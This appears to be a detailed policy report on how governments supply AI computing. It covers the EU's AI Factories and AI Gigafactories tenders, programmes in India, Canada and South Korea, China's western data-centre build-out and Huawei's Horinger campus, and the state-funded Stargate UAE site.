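| Machine ordered | 7 | Barcelona, Stuttgart, Linköping, Bologna, Luxembourg, Kajaani in Finland, and France |
| No contract by 1 September 2026 | 10 | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia, two in Poland, and Spain's second |

Both machines in the first row were planned before the programme began. Governments decided on JUPITER two and a half years before the first AI Factories, and EuroHPC JU (2026) inaugurated DAEDALUS in October 2026. Italy's factory also has new hardware, an upgrade to its older Leonardo machine, but its main computer is one of the seven on order.

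Stuttgart was the most likely site to open a machine bought for the programme before the end of 2026. EuroHPC JU (2026) launched the tender in April 2025 and signed a €55 million contract with HPE in March 2026. It scheduled delivery for the second quarter and operation for the second half of the year. Keeping to that schedule would bring the number of running machines to three. Choosing the supplier took 11 months, and the schedule gave HPE less than four months to deliver.

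The other contracts from the first group took just as long or longer. Barcelona got the first, 13 months after selection, to upgrade its existing machine (EuroHPC JU, *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5's AI Capabilities*, 2026). EuroHPC JU signed Sweden's contract in April 2026, a day before Italy's, and Luxembourg's in July (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Finland's was the sixth and by far the largest, at €387.8 million (Kelly, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, 2026). It came about 20 months after selection, and the machine is scheduled for the second half of 2027, according to the website of LUMI, the Finnish centre. France is waiting for Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale system, also due in 2027.

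An AI factory can open without a new computer. Since April 2025, the Stuttgart factory has offered start-ups training, advice and test access to computers its partners already owned, and the Barcelona factory has supported start-ups since the same month. This help is valuable but adds no computing capacity. EuroHPC JU has meanwhile moved on to a larger scheme, the AI Gigafactories, and its *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) invites bids from private consortia.

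### Who gets the time

The funders of a machine normally divide its time according to what each paid. At Stuttgart, EuroHPC JU and the German side each paid half, so each allocates half the time. At Jülich, EuroHPC JU shares the allocation of time with the Gauss Centre, an alliance of Germany's national supercomputing centres. Scientists submit proposals, which other scientists review. Companies have separate access routes, which EuroHPC JU calls playground, fast lane and large scale, and smaller firms and start-ups pay nothing.

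By January 2026 EuroHPC JU had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects since its first machines opened in late 2021, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). A node is one of the computers inside a supercomputer, and those built for AI usually hold four chips. The average award was therefore about 62,000 node hours, equivalent to running seven nodes, or fewer than 30 AI chips, for a year. A few very large awards probably raise that average, so a typical project gets less. That is enough for a laboratory to model proteins or a company to adapt an existing AI model, but far too little to train a leading model.

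Hours awarded give a rough check on whether the machines are busy, though they can differ from hours used. The eight systems in operation had 23,466 nodes, which could supply about 206 million node hours a year if they ran without stopping. EuroHPC JU pays between 35% and 50% of their running costs. If its share of the computing time is similar, it controls 72 million to 103 million node hours a year, and its awards over four years equal 17 to 24 months of that supply. Several of the largest machines opened partway through the period, so the result is consistent with either heavy use or a good deal of spare time.

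Other evidence suggests that demand exceeds supply. In its roadmap, the UK government described public systems as "routinely oversubscribed", with researchers going elsewhere or choosing smaller projects. About 130 groups applied to JUPITER's early-access programme, and reviewers chose 33 for the main round. In December 2025, three months after JUPITER's inauguration, those groups were still preparing for their first full runs.

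Free computing attracts more applicants than it can serve, so a queue alone doesn't prove that a government should buy more. Someone still has to decide who goes first. Britain plans to give more computing time to national priorities and to guarantee some for two government bodies, the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers.

### The case for owning the machines

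*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts about public computing. It was written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on AI and society. Supporters told the researchers that public computing lets universities and small firms do work that only the largest companies could otherwise afford. Some campaigners also want the public to own AI systems, so that it can decide how they develop.

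*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a September 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator at Vanderbilt University, argued that the US government should own and run computing, data and models. Under its proposal, researchers could work on hunger, disease or climate change without having to earn a return. Agencies would not depend on a single supplier that might withhold a service because its owner disagreed with government policy. Officials with technical skills would also be better at judging what contractors offer, and companies facing a public alternative might charge less.

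Existing public supercomputers best support the argument about research. Jülich gives time to physics, climate science, biology and chemistry as well as AI, and few of those users could pay commercial prices. Davies and Vipra found that most public computing still serves researchers and does little for wider public uses, such as government services.

It is harder to show that public supercomputers make governments independent. A government that owns one doesn't have to rent from Amazon or Microsoft, but it still has to buy the chips. JUPITER and Isambard-AI run on Nvidia chips, the Finnish machine will use AMD's, and the Stuttgart machine will use mostly Nvidia's, with a small section from the Dutch company Axelera. Europe has more control over assembly than over chips. The French state recently took back ownership of Bull, which will build the Finnish and Swedish machines. Davies and Vipra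 warn that public buying can strengthen the dominant chip companies unless governments also open up the market. They see a similar danger in vouchers for commercial cloud services, which are cheaper but may simply subsidise the largest providers.

Public owners are open about some of their choices. Jülich published the tests it used to compare bids, so anyone can check or reuse them. But the director of the centre that runs ARCHER2 can't explain why it is closing early. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments fix long-term targets and budgets but stay flexible about what they buy. That might have prevented both the gap left by ARCHER2's early closure and the Edinburgh cancellation.

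### Can governments hire and move fast enough?

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI industry, argued in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the Vanderbilt plan was unrealistic and that the workforce was its biggest problem. He rejected the hope, expressed in the Vanderbilt paper, of hiring "more affordable mission-driven staff". He said no such people exist in AI, because companies pay far more and public employees leave once they have the skills. He also complained that policy papers are often six months out of date, which is a long time in AI but not in government.

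Lockwood defended the Energy Department's public computing programme, in which contractors run the laboratories and companies such as IBM and HPE build the machines, but he opposed a government trying to copy everything that industry does. He also doubted that in-house work would be on time, because first-of-a-kind machines are hard to build, so they run late whoever is in charge.

Events since then mostly support him on speed. EuroHPC JU took 13 to 20 months to place orders for its first AI Factories, while SpaceXAI took Colossus 2 from the start of work to a gigawatt in 16 months. Yet public construction is not especially slow. Isambard-AI was fully open 22 months after the decision to build it, while Microsoft needed 30 months to get from cleared land to the first computing at Fairwater Atlanta, though that site is more than 100 times larger. Governments lose most of their time before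 the order, in choosing sites, running tenders and, at Edinburgh, reversing a decision. Because chips improve quickly, a buyer running a slow tender must also either name a chip at the start and receive an ageing one, or leave the choice open and be unable to finish planning the building.

Some of this can be fixed. For the first time, EPCC has a role in buying the national machine, and Parsons hopes this will shorten the time between installation and service. The Energy Department's 2025 agreements with Nvidia, Oracle and AMD go further in the direction Lockwood preferred, with companies supplying the equipment and the laboratories providing the sites and scientists.

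In *European sovereign AI*, Lockwood later regretted that the AI Factories relied on traditional supercomputing centres instead of companies that run AI systems at scale, and guessed that they would be "traditional supercomputers with AI branding". So far the description fits the two AI Factories with new machines, since both machines are general-purpose computers that governments had planned for science. Stuttgart's machine may be different, because EuroHPC JU ordered it with the kind of software that AI developers use on commercial clouds, so that a start-up can move its work across without rewriting it.

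Lockwood thought a government could never recruit enough people to build a model that competes with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Jülich, Bristol and the AI Factories have hardly tested this, because none of them is trying to build such a model. They buy complete machines from manufacturers and help other people use them, which takes dozens of specialists who already work in supercomputing centres.

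## What happens when governments contract private consortia to supply computing?

EuroHPC JU has left private consortia to build and own the AI Gigafactories. The EU and its member states will promise in advance to buy some of the computing. No consortium had won a contract by early December 2026, so the evidence is limited to the tender's design and bidders' reactions to it. India, Canada and South Korea have also turned to private suppliers, on different terms.

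### How the EU plans to buy computing

Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a consortium or a special-purpose vehicle pays for the site and its running costs. EuroHPC JU signs a framework contract with each winner on behalf of itself and the participating states, then buys access time under a series of smaller contracts. The site must open within 18 months of the first signature. Once it passes a technical audit, the public buyers pay in instalments over five years.

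EuroHPC JU had earlier planned to let each bidder choose between advance purchase and an upfront grant towards the hardware. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that the final call offers only advance purchase. The buyers therefore pay nothing if a site never opens, though they could lose years waiting for it. The consortium has to raise all the money before the site opens. A large site would earn at least €400 million from the public buyers in its first phase, or €80 million a year. At the 8% return assumed earlier, those payments are worth about €320 million on opening day.

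Half of what the public buyers first purchase from medium-sized sites, and 40% from large ones, will be ready-to-use AI services, such as hosted models, which suit public offices and small firms without AI engineers. The rest will be managed platforms for developers. Bidders fix an hourly price for each type of chip for the whole contract, and capacity added later cannot cost more per unit of performance. The consortium therefore absorbs any rise in power or staff costs, while the public buyers overpay for the first phase if the market price of computing falls.

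The call has two lots, each with an initial phase and an expansion.

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum at full size (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum IT power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per project, Phase 1 | €100m | €200m |
| EU money per project, Phase 2 | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |

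Member states must at least match the EU's money in both phases.

These sites are smaller than the name "gigafactory" suggests. EuroHPC JU's conversion table counts one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips as 7.26 H100-equivalents, so about 13,800 of them would be enough for a large gigafactory. If all seven sites were built to their full-size minimums, they would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents and 930 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 already has more than twice that computing and a third more power, according to Epoch AI, which converts chips differently. The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported a gigawatt for each site, nearly seven times the tender's minimum for a large one.

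### How much of the money is firm

The EU expects up to €10 billion of public money to draw in at least €20 billion of private investment, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The EU has set aside €1 billion for the first phase, which member states must match, so only about a fifth of the public money is firm. The other €8 billion, also split between the EU and member states, depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Bidders must still submit a binding plan to reach full size.

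The EU's contribution also cannot exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing hardware, a limit that may matter more than the €1 billion ceiling. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, which is consistent with Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per GW of IT power. At that average, and $1.16 to the euro, a 150 MW site would cost about €4.9 billion, of which €3.4 billion is hardware. The EU could then contribute about €570 million. To receive the full €1 billion, the consortium would have to build roughly 260 MW.

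If the host state matched the EU's commitment, public purchases would cover about 23% of the cost of that 150 MW site. The EU's promise makes a gigafactory easier to finance, but lenders would still have to rely on other customers for the rest. The lenders for Anthropic's chips, by contrast, had one tenant for all the racks and a backstop from Broadcom.

### Nearly two years without a contract

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the AI gigafactory plan in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Commission earmarked €20 billion for four or five sites, according to Euronews' *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says* (2025). The Council of the EU (2025) justified going beyond AI Factories on the grounds that a machine with 25,000 advanced chips could develop only middle-range models.

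Some reports have described the €20 billion as public money and others as the total cost. It was probably the total, since five sites at €4 billion to €5 billion each would cost €20 billion to €25 billion. The Next Web put the public part at €8.2 billion. If that is right, the public money has grown slightly since, but must now cover seven sites instead of five.

Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by the summer of 2025, for 60 sites in 16 countries. These were not binding, and the field narrowed to about ten groups when the terms began to emerge. At least two of those groups were reconsidering.

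| Step | Earlier plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for bids | February 2026, then May | Opened 30 July 2026 |
| Bids due, Lot 2 | 12 November, then 3 December 2026 | 30 December 2026 |
| Bids due, Lot 1 | 12 November, then 3 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Selection | Early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| First sites open | Within 18 months of contract | Probably late 2028 |

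SpaceXAI began work on Colossus 2 in the same month as von der Leyen's speech and had a gigawatt running about six weeks before the EU invited bids.

Part of the delay was legal, because EuroHPC JU could not support gigafactories until the EU adopted a new regulation in January 2026. Member states also had to commit money before the call opened, so that every bidder would know which governments would pay, but many had already passed their 2026 budgets. In March, European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from an association of AI companies, asked that states be allowed to pay in stages as projects advanced. Advance purchase meets most of this request, since states pay only after a site opens.

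Eighteen states had signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. But on 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to February to give all member states time to finish their budgets and commit funds, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The Lot 1 countries include Czechia, Denmark, Finland and France (Agence Europe).

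The same notice kept the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December, but that deadline also changed. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) carries a 30 November report by the news agency Europa Press, whose unnamed sources said the deadline had moved to 30 December to give bidders more time. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. That is plausible for Lot 2 but tight for Lot 1, where experts will have only weeks to assess bids for projects worth billions.

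### What is known of the bids

EuroHPC JU has published no list of bidders. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) linked the first extension to the fact that nobody had bid by 22 October, three weeks before bids were due, but companies rarely submit bids this large early. Under the November notice, anyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid had to start again on new forms. The number of serious bids will probably stay unknown until the deadlines pass.

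Some bidders have named themselves. Spain's consortium bidding for Lot 2 includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the software firm Multiverse Computing. By October, Spain and Portugal had promised €200 million for the first phase but had not reached an agreement on the project, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Spain had secured another €50 million for the second phase, which would need €800 million to match the EU's maximum.

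The rules were still changing in November. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had started to require more powerful chips, which pushed consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models. It named Germany, Italy and Greece as Spain's rivals. If all four bid separately in Lot 2, at least one will lose.

The Czech candidate, the communications company České Radiokomunikace (CRA), is already building the country's largest data centre near Prague and would expand it. *Sliby vs. realita* (Sedlák) reports that CRA has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German cloud company Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts. But Multiverse also belongs to the Spanish consortium, and Polarise plans to join a bid itself (Polarise, 2026). If several bids count the same few companies as customers, total demand is smaller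 than the bids' combined figures suggest.

CRA can go ahead with its current building whatever the EU decides, and other companies can also build without the EU. The Next Web reported that the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, had become less interested in the tender because it was long and complex, and was building its own data centre south of Berlin. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive said the company would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand.

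### Who would use the sites?

Deutsche Telekom's condition raises the main doubt about the plan. In *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank interface, Sieker (2025) studied how private companies fill very large sites. Some use the sites themselves, as SpaceXAI and Meta do. Others sign up an anchor customer, as Oracle did with OpenAI at Abilene, or rent to many smaller users.

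The EU says the computing is for training and running the most advanced models, a purpose that suits an anchor customer. Sieker counted 36 models that, by October 2025, had been trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a common rough threshold for the largest models. Two were from the French company Mistral, the only European developer among them. Mistral has been arranging its own computing, including a $1.2 billion investment in Sweden and a site near Paris. It has also discussed joining a French bid, though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the programme's country-by-country approach "completely stupid".

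Sieker's alternative is to pool the demand of many companies, start-ups and universities, none of which needs a huge cluster on its own. The risk is competition from neoclouds, which already serve these customers, often at lower prices. Two of the leading neoclouds, Nebius and Nscale, are European, so customers who want a European supplier can already find one. Gigafactories would have to compete on help and software. Sieker therefore wanted officials to check each bid for evidence of demand (such as letters of intent), a realistic goal, and a clear reason to choose the site over a neocloud.

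EuroHPC JU adopted much of this. It is buying managed services instead of bare chips, and bidders must show customer interest. But the scoring still favours size. A bid's business model and market strategy account for only 10% of its quality score. In a separate score for scale and service, the number of chips can earn half the points, and larger sites score higher up to 200,000 H100-equivalents. A consortium that planned cautiously around confirmed customers could therefore lose to one that promised more chips.

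Critics also object that the sites are designed for the wrong kind of work. Techzine argues that inference, which means running models for everyday use, is becoming more important than training them and can use a mix of cheaper equipment. The objection has force because training a large model from scratch usually requires thousands of chips on one very fast network, and so a single big site, while inference can be spread across several smaller ones. A rule requiring at least 75,000 H100-equivalents in one place makes most sense for training, for which Europe has the fewest customers.

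A large site can do inference as well as training, and the tender covers both. It also lets a consortium spread additional capacity over several countries. But Open Future points out that by building ahead of demand, Europe would be betting that its companies and researchers will want this kind of computing, and steering them towards it.

Responding to doubts about demand, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the plan "is not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute". He argued that European industry wants its data protected by European law, with no possibility of interference from other countries. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital or a defence supplier, whose choice of provider may be narrow, but it doesn't show how many such customers there are.

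The tender requires an EU-controlled company to lead each consortium, operational data to stay in the EU, and a European-controlled software system to be running within four years of opening. Yet American hyperscalers may be anchor customers, and the services they sell from their part of the site can fall outside the sovereignty conditions, though officials can still screen the hyperscalers' users. The European AI Forum had asked EuroHPC JU to give European firms priority and admit others only in exceptional cases. Open Future sees the compromise as a central tension in the plan, because the companies best able to fill the sites include those whose dominance the plan was meant to reduce.

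The sites also don't reduce dependence on American chips. Eighteen members of the European Parliament asked how the programme would do so, and Regnier declined to answer directly. The EU has since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware. European chips are welcome in the second phase, but bidders don't have to use them.

### India, Canada and South Korea

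The three other programmes divided the costs and risks in different ways.

| Programme | What the state pays for | Main risk to the supplier | Main risk to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Gigafactories | Access time for five years after opening | Building costs, delay and unsold capacity | Late sites, or computing that few people use |
| India | Up to 40% of the user's bill | Idle chips at a fixed low price | Subsidising projects that achieve little |
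| Canada, Cohere deal | Part of one company's computing costs | The customer cannot pay | The same customer fails, or the money goes to a foreign operator |
| South Korea, first terms | 51% of a joint company | Buying out the state, and using unproven chips | A majority share of any losses |
| South Korea, revised terms | Less than 30% of a joint company | Most of the losses | A smaller share of the losses, with less control |

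India moved fastest, because it rented chips in existing data centres. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) and a target of 10,000 chips. Suppliers bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and losing bidders could join by matching the lowest price. In January 2025 the government announced 18,693 chips, about 10,000 of which were ready to use. By late 2025 the total was about 38,000, and users paid an average of about ₹65 (less than $1) an hour after the subsidy.

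Those totals count chips that suppliers have agreed to offer, and far fewer may be in use. The best-known user, the start-up Sarvam AI, received 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months to build an Indian language model, about 11% of the 38,000. The government pays only for usage, so the supplier bears the loss on idle chips. A company that can rent the chips to somebody else can tolerate that loss, but one that had to build a €4 billion site first would find it hard to accept. India's method therefore suits a country that wants to widen access to computing more than one that wants new data centres.

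Canada supported the customer instead. Its C$2 billion computing strategy of December 2024 set aside up to C$700 million for private projects, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. The first large award, up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models, to buy computing from a new data centre in Canada. This avoided the problem Sieker identified in Europe, because the government started with a company that needed the capacity. But CoreWeave, an American neocloud, runs the data centre, so the award also brought business to a foreign supplier. The fund for smaller companies favours Canadian suppliers, covering up to two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud services and half the cost of foreign ones.

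Nobody bid for South Korea's proposed national AI computing centre by the deadline in May 2025, or when the government tried again in June. The government had proposed the centre in January, at a cost of up to 2.5 trillion won (about $1.7 billion). A joint company, 51% publicly held, would own the centre. The private partners might have had to buy back the public shares, and Korean-designed chips were to make up half the centre's total by 2030. Companies would have taken the risk of supplying almost half the capital without control and promising to use chips that customers might not want.

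That September, the government cut the public share to below 30% and dropped the buy-back and the domestic-chip requirement. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, with Naver, Kakao and KT among its members, then bid for a site at Haenam, in the south-west, and later won the project. It plans to have 15,000 advanced chips there by 2028.

The failed tenders delayed South Korea by only a few months, because the government quickly changed the conditions that companies had rejected. But the government then had a weaker bargaining position, since the Samsung group was the only bidder and the state had already given up control and its support for Korean chips. The EU started closer to the revised Korean terms, with private ownership and optional European chips. Moving a deadline does not change its remaining obstacles, which are the size of the sites and the uncertain money for the second phase.

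## How do state-directed build-outs in China and the Gulf compare?

The European Union and South Korea had to persuade private consortia to build for them. China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can act more directly, because their governments own or steer many of the companies involved and control most of the land and electricity. But none of them controls the supply of advanced chips. American companies design the best ones, and the US government decides which of these countries' companies may buy them.

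### Moving China's computing west

Most of China's technology companies and internet users are in the east, where land is scarce and electricity costs more. The western provinces have empty land, cooler weather and plenty of wind and solar power. In February 2022 the central government launched "East Data, West Computing", a plan to build data centres in the west and link them to eastern cities with fast fibre networks. The plan named eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Some hubs are in the east, because services that need an instant reply have to run near their users.

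The plan began nine months before ChatGPT appeared, so it was aimed mostly at ordinary data centres. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank, gives the plan's target as 300 exaflops of national capacity in 2025, at 32-bit precision. China had reached 246 exaflops by June 2024, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware. These totals cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so they can't be converted into H100-equivalents. In 2023, by Hanso's count, China had 633 large data centres but only 60 "intelligent computing" centres, the official name for those built for AI.

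| Party | Main role |
|---|---|
| Central government | Chooses the hubs, sets targets and restricts which chips state-funded sites can use |
| Local governments | Provide land and cheap power, and sometimes part of the money |
| State telecom companies | Build data centres and the networks that connect them |
| Private companies | Build their own campuses, buy chips and find customers |

In China, state-owned and private companies often build side by side. At Horinger, a cluster near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, Baxtel's industry directory entry *Huawei* lists six data centres of the state-owned China Telecom within two miles of a campus owned by Huawei. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, is formally private.

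Most of the money comes from outside government budgets. Introl puts public investment in the plan at $6.1 billion by August 2024, out of a total of about $28 billion, though it is unclear how the telecom companies' spending counts. Alibaba, a private company, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, nearly nine times the public sum. Its campus at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, had about 66,000 H100-equivalents by September 2025, according to Epoch AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a larger planned private project by the AI developer DeepSeek.

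### The empty data centres

Local officials in China had strong reasons to build, because a data centre counts as investment and growth even if few people use it. In March 2025 Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review reported that developers had announced more than 500 AI data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150. Chinese media estimated that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused.

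Many of the developers had little computing experience. They had built for companies training large models, and several of those companies gave up after DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could use. Remote sites were also poorly suited to inference, because users want quick replies. The rent for a server with eight H100s fell from about 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that many data centres in western China were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. It counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The central planning agency had already begun a national review and barred local governments from taking part in small data-centre projects. The industry ministry was working with the three state telecom companies to connect existing centres so that customers anywhere could rent spare computing power, and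 it wanted common standards for this by 2028. That month Xi Jinping, China's president, publicly asked whether every province needed to invest in AI and computing power.

The usage figures came from industry sources, and the government has published no national rate to check them against. Epoch AI cites a much higher figure for the Horinger area, where companies occupy about 76% of the racks. That does not necessarily contradict Reuters, because an occupied rack can sit idle for much of the day.

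By the middle of 2026 Chinese AI companies were short of computing capacity. The developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after releasing its Kimi K3 model, to save capacity for existing ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. Chips can sit idle even during a shortage, because a few hundred older chips in a remote city are of little use to a company that needs tens of thousands of new ones in one place. The planned network could use some idle chips for small jobs, but it can't combine them into one large cluster.

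### How Epoch AI measured Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated in November that Huawei's campus had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. They bought high-resolution satellite images of its three zones, where crews had demolished villages to clear the land. The three-storey buildings look nearly identical, but those in the North zone have too few cooling towers for AI servers, so they excluded that zone. The other zones had four complete buildings with heavy cooling, and the researchers used Epoch AI's cooling model to estimate their capacity at 286 MW of IT power.

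They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves between the moments the satellite records each colour. Three buildings were running by August. The fourth was finished but had shown no activity, and the researchers expected it to open by December.

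Huawei does not disclose how many chips it has installed. The researchers used estimates of its chip sales and assumed that each chip went into service four months after its sale, so they could infer which chips a building holds from its opening date. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, which gives a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows Epoch AI's timeline for the site.

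| Date | Event | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Crews begin clearing land | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | First building opens | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building opens | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building opens | 170 | 81,000 |
| Late December 2026 | Fourth building due | 216 | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 | Fifth building due | 351 | 141,000 |

The 7% figure is quite uncertain. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of the 1.11 million that Epoch AI had estimated for Colossus 2 in August. A few days before publication, Epoch AI cut its central figure from 89,000. The estimate assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty, as they are across the Horinger area. If Huawei had filled them all, the campus would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 10% of Colossus 2's August total. Colossus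 2 has since grown to 1,475,000, which lowers the central estimate of the share from 7% to 5.5%.

The gap is about 18-fold because Colossus 2 uses 7.3 times as much IT power and its newer Nvidia chips deliver 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. More buildings and power would close only the difference in IT power, and only if Huawei had chips to put in them. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips worldwide. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, less than half of what Colossus 2 has now.

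Horinger is among the largest AI sites in China. Of the others that Cottier and Bye examined, only two probably matched or slightly exceeded it: another Huawei campus, at Wuhu in the east, and one in Inner Mongolia owned by the data-centre company VNET. A comparison of single sites is a poor guide to China's total capacity, which is spread over many more places.

### The chips that Beijing can't order

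China's government can assign land, approve a project, direct a state-owned grid company to connect it and change the price of power. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The subsidy offset the cost of the extra electricity those chips need. The same month, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and to remove any already installed if the project was less than 30% complete.

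These measures guarantee Huawei customers without increasing its supply of chips. Since October 2022, the US has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose best stable production line was running above 93% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed foreign sales.

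The AI developer Z.ai, also private, says it has switched on a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips. At Horinger's ratio of chips to IT power, a site that size would need about 665,000 chips, roughly four-fifths of the 812,000 that Huawei shipped in all of 2025. The site is therefore unlikely to have all its chips installed, although the building may well be ready.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing as Nvidia. The longer Epoch AI report behind that article projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's memory by smuggling in ten times its domestic supply, it would produce only about a ninth as much computing. These projections depend on the export controls staying in place.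 The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

Chinese companies partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which they could use over the internet without importing them. A US rule closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Hart (2026) reports in *Huawei Ascend 910C Closes Gap With Nvidia H100* that the new rules also limit Chinese chip designers to older production methods at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

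The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign access. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. But Moonshot depended on computers abroad even though China has abundant power and many half-empty data centres, which is good evidence that chips are the tighter limit.

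### Stargate UAE

Unlike China's build-out, the Gulf projects depend on Washington's approval to buy American chips. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a 5 GW campus there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW site for OpenAI.

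G42, an Emirati AI company, leads Stargate UAE, and its subsidiary Khazna is the builder. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will run the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips too. If that is right, nearly all of the funding is state-linked, for a site that an American company will use. At Abilene, private investors own the buildings and Oracle owns the chips.

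In return for access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the first large sale, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. These would draw roughly 50 to 70 MW, a quarter to a third of the first 200 MW.

Reported agreements would later allow 100,000 advanced chips a year. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will open in early 2028, before G42's own date, with about 2 million H100-equivalents. If all the chips were Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which EuroHPC JU counts as 7.26 H100-equivalents each, the site would need about 280,000 of them, or nearly three years' allowance. The projection is therefore plausible only if licences become more generous or deliveries start unusually early.

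| Date | What the developers said about the first 200 MW |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Delivery in 2026; the full 1 GW in three years |
| December 2025 | Ready in the third quarter of 2026 |
| June 2026 | Operational before the end of the year |
| December 2026 | Both buildings finished, commissioning about to start |

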